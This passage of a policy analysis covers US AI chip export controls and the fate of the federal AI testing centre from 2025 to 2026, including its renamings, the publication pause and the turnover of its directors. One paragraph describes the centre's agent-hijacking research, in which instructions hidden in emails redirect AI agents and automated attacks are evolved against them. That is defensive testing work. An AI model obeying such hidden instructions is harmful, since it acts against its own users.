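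The same document finally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But licences for Southeast Asia look much like what the diffusion rule would have required. The Trump administration rejected a worldwide system, then rebuilt part of it for the countries where diversion seemed most likely. Elsewhere it has loosened controls. In July 2026 it let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there receive advanced chips without a licence, citing military cooperation and a May 2025 agreement on AI.

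Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Huang believed the chips were diverted after computer makers had bought them, and said Nvidia had never knowingly sold to a smuggler. Nvidia has developed software to locate its chips, but he conceded that not every customer or country would accept it. An official said that day that the Justice Department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Lutnick is due to appear before the committee on 17 December, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

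Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the Commerce Department. On the day of the hearing, Scott agreed to attach three export-control bills to the yearly defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. The ban on Blackwell chips now depends on a review policy that the bureau could change overnight, as it did for the H200, so a statute would matter even if it changed nothing for Nvidia at first. Former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt opposes adding chip limits to the defence bill, arguing in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that they would harm the American chip industry.

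### What caused each change

The table sorts the main changes by their most likely cause. "Same administration" covers cases where a government changed its mind or fixed its own rules.

| Date | Change | Effect | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for top chips to China | Tighter | Same administration |
| October 2023 | Lower-performing chips and Chinese firms abroad covered | Tighter | Same administration |
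| January 2025 | Worldwide diffusion rule | Tighter | Same administration |
| April 2025 | H20 stopped | Tighter | Event abroad (DeepSeek) |
| May 2025 | Diffusion rule withdrawn | Looser | New party |
| July 2025 | H20 released | Looser | Event abroad (rare-earth talks) |
| September 2025 | Blacklist extended to affiliates | Tighter | Same administration |
| November 2025 | Affiliates rule suspended | Looser | Event abroad (trade truce) |
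| December 2025 | H200 sales allowed | Looser | Same administration |
| July 2026 | Licence-free chips for the Emirates | Looser | New party |
| November 2026 | Remote access and five more countries covered | Tighter | Same administration |

By this count, six changes occurred within one administration, three were due to events abroad, and two were due to the new party. Some of these classifications are judgment calls. The H20 stop could count as the new party's decision, since Biden's officials had not restricted that chip, and its release could count as a simple change of mind. The Emirates decision is also hard to classify, but it grew out of the country-by-country deals that Trump's officials preferred to Biden's tiers. However these cases are classified, the new party accounts for a minority of the changes.

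But the count probably understates how much the election mattered. It gives equal weight to withdrawing a rule that nobody had yet had to obey and permitting the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200s. A president from Biden's party might well not have allowed those sales.

### A steady aim, or security for sale?

The White House told *Newsweek* on the day of the hearing that its policy had been "very consistent", with the most advanced chips going to American companies and not to Chinese shell companies. Kessler defended the H200 rule by arguing that controls should evolve with technology and that sales under controlled conditions strengthen the American technology ecosystem. At the hearing, Huang likewise argued that American companies should be free to compete abroad with older products. The reasoning, which David Sacks also promoted while at the White House, is that Chinese developers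 who can't buy American chips will build on Huawei's instead. The law firm Morrison Foerster also sees a long-term trend towards tighter controls since 2022, though "in fits and starts".

Critics think the government has been trading national security for money or favours. Senator Elizabeth Warren said at the hearing that Huang had spent years raising Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk, and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She also alleged that his friends in the administration stood to make money from the sales. Katie Britt, a Republican senator, shared the concern. When Huang argued for selling older chips, she called it "totally unacceptable".

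Defenders of the sales can reply that the H200 is a generation behind Blackwell, that the volume cap and laboratory tests limit the danger, and that few of the chips have arrived. Critics answer that even an older American chip can be better than what Chinese factories can supply in quantity. They can also point out that officials approved the 879,000 chips without knowing that Beijing would hold up most of them.

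Policy has been consistent on the most advanced chips, which neither president allowed China to buy. For the next most advanced chips, the aim has changed, not just the means. The performance limit for case-by-case review is now more than four times the 2023 threshold, and letting China have chips one generation old is close to the approach that Sullivan rejected in 2022.

The revenue terms are also hard to explain as security policy, because giving the US Treasury a quarter of the price does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military. But a government that wanted only revenue would probably not have stopped H20 sales in the first place, or made it harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia's chips abroad. Trump's officials seem to have treated access to chips as something to bargain with and tightened the rules when the danger or embarrassment became too great.

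## How the US testing centre was renamed, redirected and moved

The Commerce Department also houses the US testing centre, and no administration has closed it. But since June 2025, Trump's officials have changed its name twice, rewritten its list of tasks, told it to stop publishing test results and begun to put its leaders under the White House. The second renaming, the instruction to stop publishing and the change in who oversees its leaders all came more than a year after the change of party.

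### From safety institute to standards centre

The AI Safety Institute's early plans went beyond national security. In March 2024 its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described a vision of reducing the risks of AI models, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. This included watermarking, or marking AI-made content so that people can recognise it. The institute also talked to allied governments about a level playing field for global companies.

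Lutnick's statement of June 2025 gave the renamed centre six tasks. The table compares them with what the institute had been doing.

| Area | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Lutnick's list, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing American models | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
| Guidance for developers | Draft guidelines | Kept, as guidelines on security and help with voluntary standards |
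| AI-made content | Watermarking | Not on the list |
| Foreign models | No published tests of Chinese models | Compare them with American ones and look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other governments | Cooperation with allies | Opposition to "burdensome" regulation, and American dominance of standards |

None of the six tasks includes the word "safety", but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the unit's main role as "more or less the same", which is fair as far as testing goes. The Commerce Department also kept the unit inside NIST.

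The diplomatic task changed more and was almost reversed, since staff who had looked for common ground with allied governments now had orders to argue against some of those governments' rules. They still worked with their foreign counterparts. The centre stayed in an international network of testing institutes, which has since dropped "safety" from its name, and in 2026 it worked jointly with the UK institute.

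The centre also took on new work. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. It wrote papers on the statistics of AI testing and on monitoring models after release. It agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, evaluate AI tools before agencies use them.

### How many evaluations became public

NIST's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations, from 5 May 2026, is good evidence that testing survived the change of party. But very few of those evaluations ever became public. NIST's list of the centre's publications and an earlier version of the list include only four evaluations of named companies' models or of unreleased ones up to that date:

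- two joint tests with the UK institute in 2024, both before the model's release
- the September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models
- an evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026

Four of the 40 tests would be a tenth, but the public may have seen a smaller share. NIST gave the figure of 40 while describing agreements with developers, so it may not include the tests of DeepSeek's models, which the centre could run without an agreement because anyone can download them. If the figure also excludes work from before June 2025, it doesn't include the two joint tests either, and the public may have seen none of the 40. The list of four may be incomplete, so the best estimate is between none and a handful.

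Testing unreleased models requires some secrecy, because a company that lends one to the government will not want the model's weaknesses made public before it has fixed them. The UK institute also depends on companies' cooperation, but more of its findings become public. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the American centre. Transformer is a news site on AI policy funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also funds work on AI safety.

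### The direction to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including the White House's National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had directed the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the story, the pause would last while the government carried out Trump's 2 June order on frontier models. Officials expected the centre to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

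The direction came amid growing concern that models like Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. There is a reasonable security argument for withholding some results, because a detailed report on what a model can do might help an attacker choose which one to use.

Officials also competed over who would do the testing. Trump's order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but not the Commerce Department, to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Some officials thought the order gave a new group a job the centre was already doing, and the *Journal* described it as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A week before the *Journal*'s story, OpenAI had called on the government to strengthen the centre.

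Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the pause in a letter dated 26 June. Budd (2026) addressed it to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and merely copied in Lutnick, whose department runs the centre. This suggests that he thought the decision was up to the White House.

The letter is friendly to the administration. Budd agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical and asked that the two bodies work together and that the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". His main reasons were that open findings help other researchers and testing groups build on the work, and that the centre's public reports on DeepSeek had shown American businesses the security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He based his case on competition with China, not on distrust of American AI companies. His staff released the letter four days later as *Budd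 Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

The pause was partial. NIST has since posted the centre's assessments of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, and of GLM-5.3, which came out in August. It has also posted guidance on how developers should prepare for incidents while training and testing models. The draft guidance of November 2026 deals with measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives to someone attempting a task such as making a weapon. The Associated Press therefore overstated the pause when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

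Both assessments are of Chinese models, the kind of report Budd had praised, though there is no evidence that his letter was decisive. This pattern fits the security argument, since an official report on GLM-5.2 reveals little about a model that anyone can download and test. But it would also suit an administration that wanted to publicise the flaws of Chinese models and keep quiet about those of American ones. It is hard to tell these motives apart without knowing what the unpublished reports contain. Members of Congress began asking about those reports in August.

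### "Super intelligence"

Trump proposed the new term at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc pointed out that the order that followed cites no other consultation.

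Trump signed the order on 29 September, about a week after his speech. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) requires agencies to use the new term in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old words wherever the order applies, according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Trump exempted existing regulations, contracts, grants and archives.

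For now, "super intelligence" has the legal meaning that the US Code already gave "artificial intelligence", which covers ordinary prediction software as well as frontier models. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for a system far more capable than people. Kratsios's deadline for proposing a new definition to Congress was 28 November.

By the next afternoon, NIST had put the new term at the top of its main web page on AI, which dates from 2017 and now appears as NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017). The testing centre became CAISSI, a name that adopts the new term and also puts "innovation" before "standards".

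Apart from the terminology, the main edit to the centre's six tasks concerns its partners inside NIST. The 2025 list named the Information Technology Laboratory as a partner on standards, while the current list refers only to "NIST staff". The main practical drawback of the renaming is confusion, because anyone looking for the centre's record has to search under three names, all of which appear in NIST's own list of publications.

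### Who the centre answers to

The White House was involved in running the centre well before anyone proposed moving its staff. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it jointly with the Commerce Department, a senior department official told The Information. The invitation helps explain why Cairncross was giving the centre directions in June.

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeated the report, which did not name the officials. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

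Four weeks later, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the Associated Press described an informal reporting line. It is looser than that plan, and no public document records it. Officially, the centre still reports to NIST's director.

Meanwhile, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had announced on 4 October, also has an interest in the centre's work. Its four leaders are:

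- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whom Trump also made his "AI czar"
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce

The four report directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ANI. Their job includes managing the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. This overlaps with the centre's assignment as the "primary point of contact" for the AI industry.

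None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, and neither Kratsios nor Cairncross is among them. The move is meant to improve coordination, but if the October plan goes ahead, the centre's leaders will answer to two White House officials while a different team coordinates AI policy.

### Better coordination or muted findings?

The best argument for moving the centre closer to the White House is that its work had little influence where it was. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which took the models offline for a time. The centre seems to have tested the model involved only days earlier, and its staff worked in the department that made the decision. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended on a struggle among people with access to Trump, including Bessent, Wiles and David Sacks, and the test results had little effect. Testers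 who worked near those people might be harder to ignore. Some supporters also hope a higher profile would bring the centre more money.

Critics worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings, including those on cyberattacks and biological weapons, to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, who works on AI at the Federation of American Scientists, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy.

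The critics fear that the centre's findings could be altered in future, not that anyone has altered them already. Suppressing findings is a separate risk, and it has a precedent. Cairncross, one of the two people the centre's leaders would answer to, helped stop its reports in June.

But he did that while the centre still answered to NIST, so its distance from the White House gave its reports little protection. Moving three officials might make such directions easier to give, but the power to give them already exists. A settled practice of publishing results would probably protect the findings better than the centre's place in the organisation chart. Federal testers have such a practice for cars, which they crash into walls before sharing the data with the public, but the testing centre has none for American models.

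### Ten million dollars or fifteen?

The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026, with the UK institute getting almost six times as much.

The two accounts are consistent. Besides its yearly money from Congress, the centre has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology, and the loan is spread over two years. Transformer adds half of it to the 2026 budget:

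$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million

The Associated Press leaves out the loan. The British side of the comparison is much the same in both accounts. A UK budget of about $85 million would match both descriptions, at 8.5 times the smaller American figure and 5.7 times the larger one.

The smaller figure better reflects what the centre can count on, because the loan lasts only two years and loans normally have to be repaid, but the larger one is closer to what it can spend in 2026. By either figure, the UK institute is far bigger, with more than three times the staff, although most companies that make the leading models are American. A House bill would allow the centre up to $20 million, still less than a quarter of the British budget.

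### Does the centre fit the research on closing agencies?

Government agencies may close more often than people assume. An early study by Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended by the 1970s, but his method missed any agency that was both created and closed between 1923 and 1973, so his sample favoured survivors.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by using the official directory of the US government to list the 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, including those that had closed. Like Thrower's work on executive orders, the study uses survival analysis, applied to 6,550 yearly entries. It estimates each agency's hazard, the chance that it closes in a given year if it has lasted until then. The estimates account for factors including wars, unemployment and whether the agency had its own line in the budget.

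Lewis writes that 62% of the agencies had closed by the end of 1997, but his own count of 251 out of 426 makes the correct figure 59%. That is still far above what Kaufman's work suggested.

Closures were more common when an agency's likely opponents held power. The risk of closure at any given time was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. That risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when the parties shared power. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action.

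The hazard was highest when control of both branches switched from one party to the other. Lewis puts the increase at 236%, but he seems to have added the separate effects. In this type of model the effects multiply, and his published estimates imply a hazard nearly five times as high.

By these measures the testing centre was in a risky position in 2025. Officials had created it without a statute under a Democratic president, and Republicans then won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Republicans already held the House when the centre began, so this was not quite the worst case. Multiplying Lewis's estimates for a president of the other party and for one-party control gives a hazard just over three times that of a similar agency with a friendly president and a divided government.

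The centre nevertheless stayed open, and it has not come close to being terminated under Lewis's definition. He counts an agency as terminated if its name, location and function all change, even if many of its staff stay, but not if it only changes its name or moves whole into a larger body. The centre has had new names and some new tasks, but it is still in NIST. Sending three officials to the White House would not count as termination, though moving the whole unit there with a different function might.

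The comparison is loose. Lewis left out research institutions and offices too small to appear in the government directory, so his data might not have included a $10 million unit inside NIST.

One of his examples is closer to what happened. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics had angered members of Congress with its cotton price forecasts, and Southern conservatives with a survey of a Mississippi community. When the Eisenhower administration came in, Agriculture Secretary Ezra Taft Benson closed the bureau and divided its functions between two other services. In 2026, officials who wanted fewer public reports from the testing centre had the easier option of leaving it open and telling it to stop publishing.

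The administration also had reasons to keep the centre. It was producing evidence about Chinese models that the administration could use, and it had supporters among Republicans and at the companies it tested. Lewis assumes that a new party will want to close agencies its opponents created, which is a sensible starting point for hundreds of agencies but doesn't describe this one very well.

Lewis recognised that an agency can survive in name only. He thought the share of terminated agencies might be even higher if researchers also counted those whose mission had changed so much that they had become different agencies. The testing centre hasn't changed that much. Its staff still test frontier models for many of the dangers that worried officials in 2024, but the public sees even less of what they find.

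## What turnover does to staff and leadership

The testing centre kept most of its work after the change of party, but three directors left between February 2025 and July 2026. The head of NIST has been standing in since then. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which also helps test AI models, has lost a third of its staff.

### How people leave, and what protects them

Political appointees have the least protection because they serve only as long as the president wants them. In *Reconsidering the Politics-Administration Divide*, Krause and Lewis (2024) estimate that they make up only about one in a thousand of the government's 2.8 million civilian employees.

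Recent hires can also lose their jobs easily. Most new federal employees spend a year or two on probation so that managers can judge their work. During that time, a manager can dismiss them without the full procedure, and they have little right to appeal. A new administration can therefore use probationary status to identify people who are easy to fire, which in a young office includes nearly everyone.

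Career officials who have finished probation are much harder to fire. The agency usually has to give notice and a reason, and the official can appeal to an outside board. Agencies can avoid much of this through a reduction in force, which abolishes jobs instead of firing individuals. President Reagan pushed out thousands of civil servants that way in the 1980s (Napolio 2025, *Presidential assertions of power over the bureaucracy are nothing new*). He also froze hiring and put loyal appointees into agencies.

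Napolio thinks Trump has followed the same strategy, but much more aggressively. By April 2025 the administration had fired tens of thousands of people, and opponents had filed at least 25 lawsuits.

Trump has also weakened job protections for career officials who work on policy. On his first day back in office, he revived a job category from the end of his first term, now called Schedule Policy/Career. Officials moved into it remain career employees but can no longer appeal a dismissal. The Office of Personnel Management finished the rule in February 2026 and expected it to cover about 50,000 posts. Unions have challenged the policy in court. Someone who writes guidance for AI companies might fit the category, though an engineer who only runs tests would be an odd fit.

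An acting head often fills a vacant post. If the post requires Senate confirmation, the law limits how long an acting head can serve, normally to 210 days. Axios (2025) calculated in February that this limit would let Craig Burkhardt, then NIST's acting director, stay until roughly August. Arvind Raman did not take office as NIST's director until 30 June 2026, more than 17 months into Trump's term. Acting heads were also common at lower levels, and a June 2025 presentation by NIST (2025) listed six, including the chief counsel, the chief financial officer and the head of the office that coordinates standards.

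The 210-day limit does not apply to the director of the testing centre, whom the Commerce Department appoints without Senate confirmation. An acting director can serve for as long as the department likes.

### What elections do to agencies

Some senior career officials leave when presidents change, even though career officials are supposed to stay. Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis studied federal personnel records from 1988 to 2011 in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (2021). They found that senior career staff were more likely to leave after a presidential election, particularly if their agency's outlook differed from the new president's.

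Krause and Lewis studied 139 federal agencies from 2002 to 2022, comparing estimates of how well each agency performed with how closely its goals matched the president's. They define performance as how competently an agency does the job the law gives it. Politicians of both parties could in principle agree on that even if they disliked the law.

Agencies out of line with the president did worse than those in line with him. The gap appeared only after his first year and grew over the rest of the term. Krause and Lewis attribute the delay to the time a president needs to act through appointees, budgets and legislation.

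A mismatch between an agency and a new president might hurt the agency's work for several reasons. An agency often depends on outside groups, which may stop helping when its direction changes. Career staff who push the president's agenda too eagerly may harm their prospects inside the agency and with organisations that might hire them later. Presidents may also bring in loyalists and reorganise the agency, which disrupts its work even if the new goals are reasonable.

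An acting head can be a loyalist. In November 2017 Trump made his budget director, Mick Mulvaney, acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Mulvaney had wanted to abolish when he was in Congress. Consumer groups that had supported the bureau turned against its leadership and would not help him pursue a narrower mission for it.

The study is a limited guide to 2025. It finds a correlation, which other differences between agencies could partly explain. Its data also end in 2022, after a long period in which agencies' budgets and staff numbers had changed little, so an agency that loses a third of its staff can't count on having a year before its work suffers.

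The testing centre fits the pattern only loosely. Its worst trouble came in Trump's second year, as Krause and Lewis would predict, when it lost two directors and was ordered to stop publishing. But by then the administration was worried about Mythos and wanted somebody to test frontier models, so the centre's work was probably closer to the president's goals than it had been a year earlier. Krause and Lewis do treat alignment as temporary, but they expect it to shift when the presidency changes hands, and here the same president seems to have changed his view.

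### Three directors in eighteen months

Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, came from Biden's White House, where, according to NIST, she was a special assistant to the president for economic policy. She left on 5 February 2025, 16 days after Trump took office, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). Her departure was unsurprising. In a farewell post on LinkedIn, she wrote that she was confident the institute's future was bright, although nobody outside the administration knew what it planned for the institute.

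The centre then seems to have had no permanent director for more than 14 months. When NIST briefed its outside advisers on AI in March 2026, the centre's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, introduced its work.

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, was the next choice. Accounts of his removal differ:

- The Commerce Department picked someone else while Burns was still going through the paperwork for new staff, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The department thanked him for being willing to serve and gave no reason beyond wanting to go in a different direction.
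- The Associated Press story carried by ABC News puts it more bluntly: the centre's director "was hired and then fired within days".
- The White House stepped in to remove him four days into the job, according to Transformer, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic.

The Associated Press and Transformer agree that he was gone within days, but the motive is less certain. Hostility toward Anthropic is a plausible explanation, because the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon and Hegseth had declared it a supply-chain risk. However, Mitchell notes that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos at the time, so the government was not avoiding Anthropic altogether.

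The department's new choice, Chris Fall, had spent much of his career managing government science. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and held several posts at the Office of Naval Research. He then spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, and was advising the deputy commerce secretary when he got the job, according to Bennet. He had a much less specialised background in frontier models than Burns had.

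Fall's resignation became public on 20 July, after three months in the job. A Commerce official then told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). In April, however, the department had announced him as "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, and the statement it gave Mitchell did not mention a time limit. Both accounts could be true, but the later one was also convenient for a department that had just lost its second director in three months.

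Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting director three weeks after starting his main job at NIST. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre still lacked one.

### How long the centre had a permanent director

| Head of the centre | Period | Days as permanent director since 20 January 2025 |
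|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Until 5 February 2025 | 16 |
| No permanent director | February 2025 to April 2026 | 0 |
| Collin Burns | April 2026 | 4 |
| Chris Fall | 23 April to 20 July 2026 | 88 |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | 0 |

There were 657 days between Trump's inauguration and the Associated Press report:

(16 + 4 + 88) ÷ 657 = 16%

So the centre had a permanent director for about a sixth of the time. Fall's dates are approximate, because they run from the announcement of his appointment to that of his resignation, but a few days either way would hardly change the share. It would fall to 3% if his job was temporary from the start, because only Kelly's 16 days and Burns's four would then count.

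The post was empty for 14 months before Burns, and that vacancy accounts for most of the lost time. The two departures of 2026 account for far less, though people who follow AI policy paid a lot of attention to them.

A permanent director might not have given the centre more influence. Its staff's tests had little effect on the decision to restrict Mythos and Fable, even though Fall was in the post at the time and held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials.

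### The threat to probationary staff

Soon after Kelly left, the people she had hired were at risk of losing their jobs. Axios reported later in February 2025 that the administration was going to include the institute in its mass firing of probationary employees. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the office was so new. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, was firing such employees across the government.

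There were signs that the institute had become a target because it worked on AI safety. Its staff had not been invited to a summit in Paris a week earlier, where Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

But the same round of cuts was expected to affect more than half of the staff at CHIPS for America, a NIST programme that pays companies to make chips in the United States and has nothing to do with AI safety. That suggests officials were mainly firing whoever was easiest to fire. Axios left open whether they were targeting AI safety, and it is hard to tell from outside, since a new office working on an unpopular subject would face cuts either way.

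It is also unclear how many of the institute's staff lost their jobs in the end. Some agencies dismissed people that winter and then took them back. The institute kept enough staff to continue testing, and by September 2025 it had published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models.

Jim Secreto, who had been deputy chief of staff to Biden's commerce secretary, opposed the cuts at the time. He argued that even if Trump and Lutnick wanted a different policy, they would need technical, nonpartisan staff to carry it out. He had an obvious interest in protecting what the Biden administration had built, but events have since supported his argument. Little more than a year later, officials alarmed by Mythos needed people who knew how to test a frontier model, and the centre was one of the few places in government that had them.

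### Who stayed and what continued

Mark Latonero has had a staff page at NIST since January 2022 and has advised the agency on AI and international cooperation. In August 2025 he was the renamed centre's head of international engagement, according to NIST's *Mark Latonero (Fed)* (2022). His job therefore continued while Lutnick was giving the centre the new task of opposing foreign regulation.

Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on getting language models to do what people intend, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer. He kept that title for a year after the centre dropped "safety" from its name. He has probably left since then, because he now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit he founded, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

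The slides from NIST's March 2026 briefing (NIST 2026) are the best record of the centre's work without a director. Staff were testing models for general abilities and for dangerous ones in hacking, chemistry and biology. The centre also chaired a taskforce with specialists from the Pentagon, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA) and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce's findings went to national security agencies for their own use.

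One line of research continued through the change of party. In January 2025 the institute published early experiments on agent hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make it do something its user didn't ask for. The staff had built a copy of an office software suite for these tests, with thousands of realistic files. They later built a system that keeps modifying its attacks and retains the ones that work best. They used it to measure how much effort it takes to hijack a given model, and found that Chinese models were easier to hijack than American ones.

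Companies kept cooperating too. Their agreements with the centre set aside the usual terms of service so that testers could try to break the models' safeguards. The centre had received about 400 responses to a public request for advice on securing AI agents. This is some evidence that the first problem Krause and Lewis describe, the loss of outside partners, had not occurred, at least by then.

The slides are NIST's own account of itself, so they show what the centre was working on more reliably than how well it was doing. Still, a technical unit can evidently keep working for more than a year without a permanent head if enough of its staff stay. The UK institute has likewise kept finding weaknesses in the leading companies' models under an interim director, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, who has been in the post since September 2025.

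### Deeper cuts at the cyber agency

CISA helps protect power grids, hospitals and other essential services from attack. By June 2026 the administration had cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The agency had lacked a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office, and the White House was proposing to cut another $700 million from its budget. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, is a frequent critic of the administration.

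That month Trump's order on frontier models gave CISA, the Treasury and the National Security Agency the job of setting up classified tests. The National Security Agency had avoided steep cuts, but the administration had removed several of its leaders in 2025, which the Brennan Center calls a politically motivated purge. The center doubts that the Treasury can make up for the weakness of the other two agencies, because the department knows about threats to banks but not about the wider risks from AI.

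One part of the administration had spent a year shrinking CISA, an agency that another part then needed. CISA may get new people for the job, but the order doesn't specify how the agency should staff the work.

### Changes among White House advisers

White House AI policy staff have also turned over quickly, even without an election. Lynne Parker and Dean Ball left the White House science office soon after the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, as FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan* reported. Ball wrote that he thought other people were better suited to carrying out the plan, and that he had not left over policy or been pushed out.

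David Sacks stepped down in March 2026, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June. But Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was reportedly continuing their work inside the White House (Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026)). Baasch had helped them press Congress to override state AI laws.

These departures probably did less damage than the ones at CISA. Someone who has worked with an adviser for a year can take over that adviser's arguments fairly easily. It is harder to replace people who know how an agency handled earlier attacks and whom to call at a power company during the next one.

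### How much expertise went with them?

The departures and vacancies are well documented, but the loss of expertise is mostly inferred from them, and that inference is stronger in some places than in others.

Turnover has had a strong effect on staff at CISA. The Brennan Center writes that the cuts "wiped out decades of in-house expertise" and damaged morale. It doesn't measure the effects, such as slower warnings or missed attacks, but an agency that loses nearly all its senior career officials almost certainly loses much of what they knew.

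The case that turnover did harm is weaker at the testing centre. The Associated Press mentions departures but gives no number, and Transformer reported in July 2026 that the centre's technical staff was still widely regarded as some of the best in Washington. The UK institute does find more weaknesses in companies' models, but it is so much larger that it would probably do so even if nobody had left the American centre.

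Hiring may be the bigger problem. Machine-learning researchers can usually earn much more at an AI company, and the government's treatment of Burns is unlikely to have encouraged others with his background to apply. At the March 2026 briefing, before Burns arrived, NIST asked its advisers how to recruit talented AI researchers faster, but six months later the centre had no openings.

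## The return of pre-release testing in 2026

The specialists who had stayed at the testing centre were soon in demand. Between April and July 2026, with no change of president or governing party, the Trump administration signed new testing agreements, issued an order on frontier models, and interrupted or delayed the release of models from two American companies.

### From Mythos to the May agreements

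Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to a limited group of users because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Older models could also find flaws, but Mythos and its closest competitors stood out for their ability to chain several exploits into a more sophisticated attack, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. Chaining matters because a single flaw often gets an intruder only part of the way into a network.

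Officials now had to judge a model that could threaten banks and power companies, and they had little experience testing models without the developer's help. A former federal official told CyberScoop that earlier government testing had involved "a lot of hand holding" by companies, who explained what they expected a model to do. The official thought agencies now felt ready to test models themselves.

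Anthropic helped design the government's response. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, says the company had worked with officials for ten weeks on the approach behind Trump's June order, which puts the start around 21 April. The company was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time.

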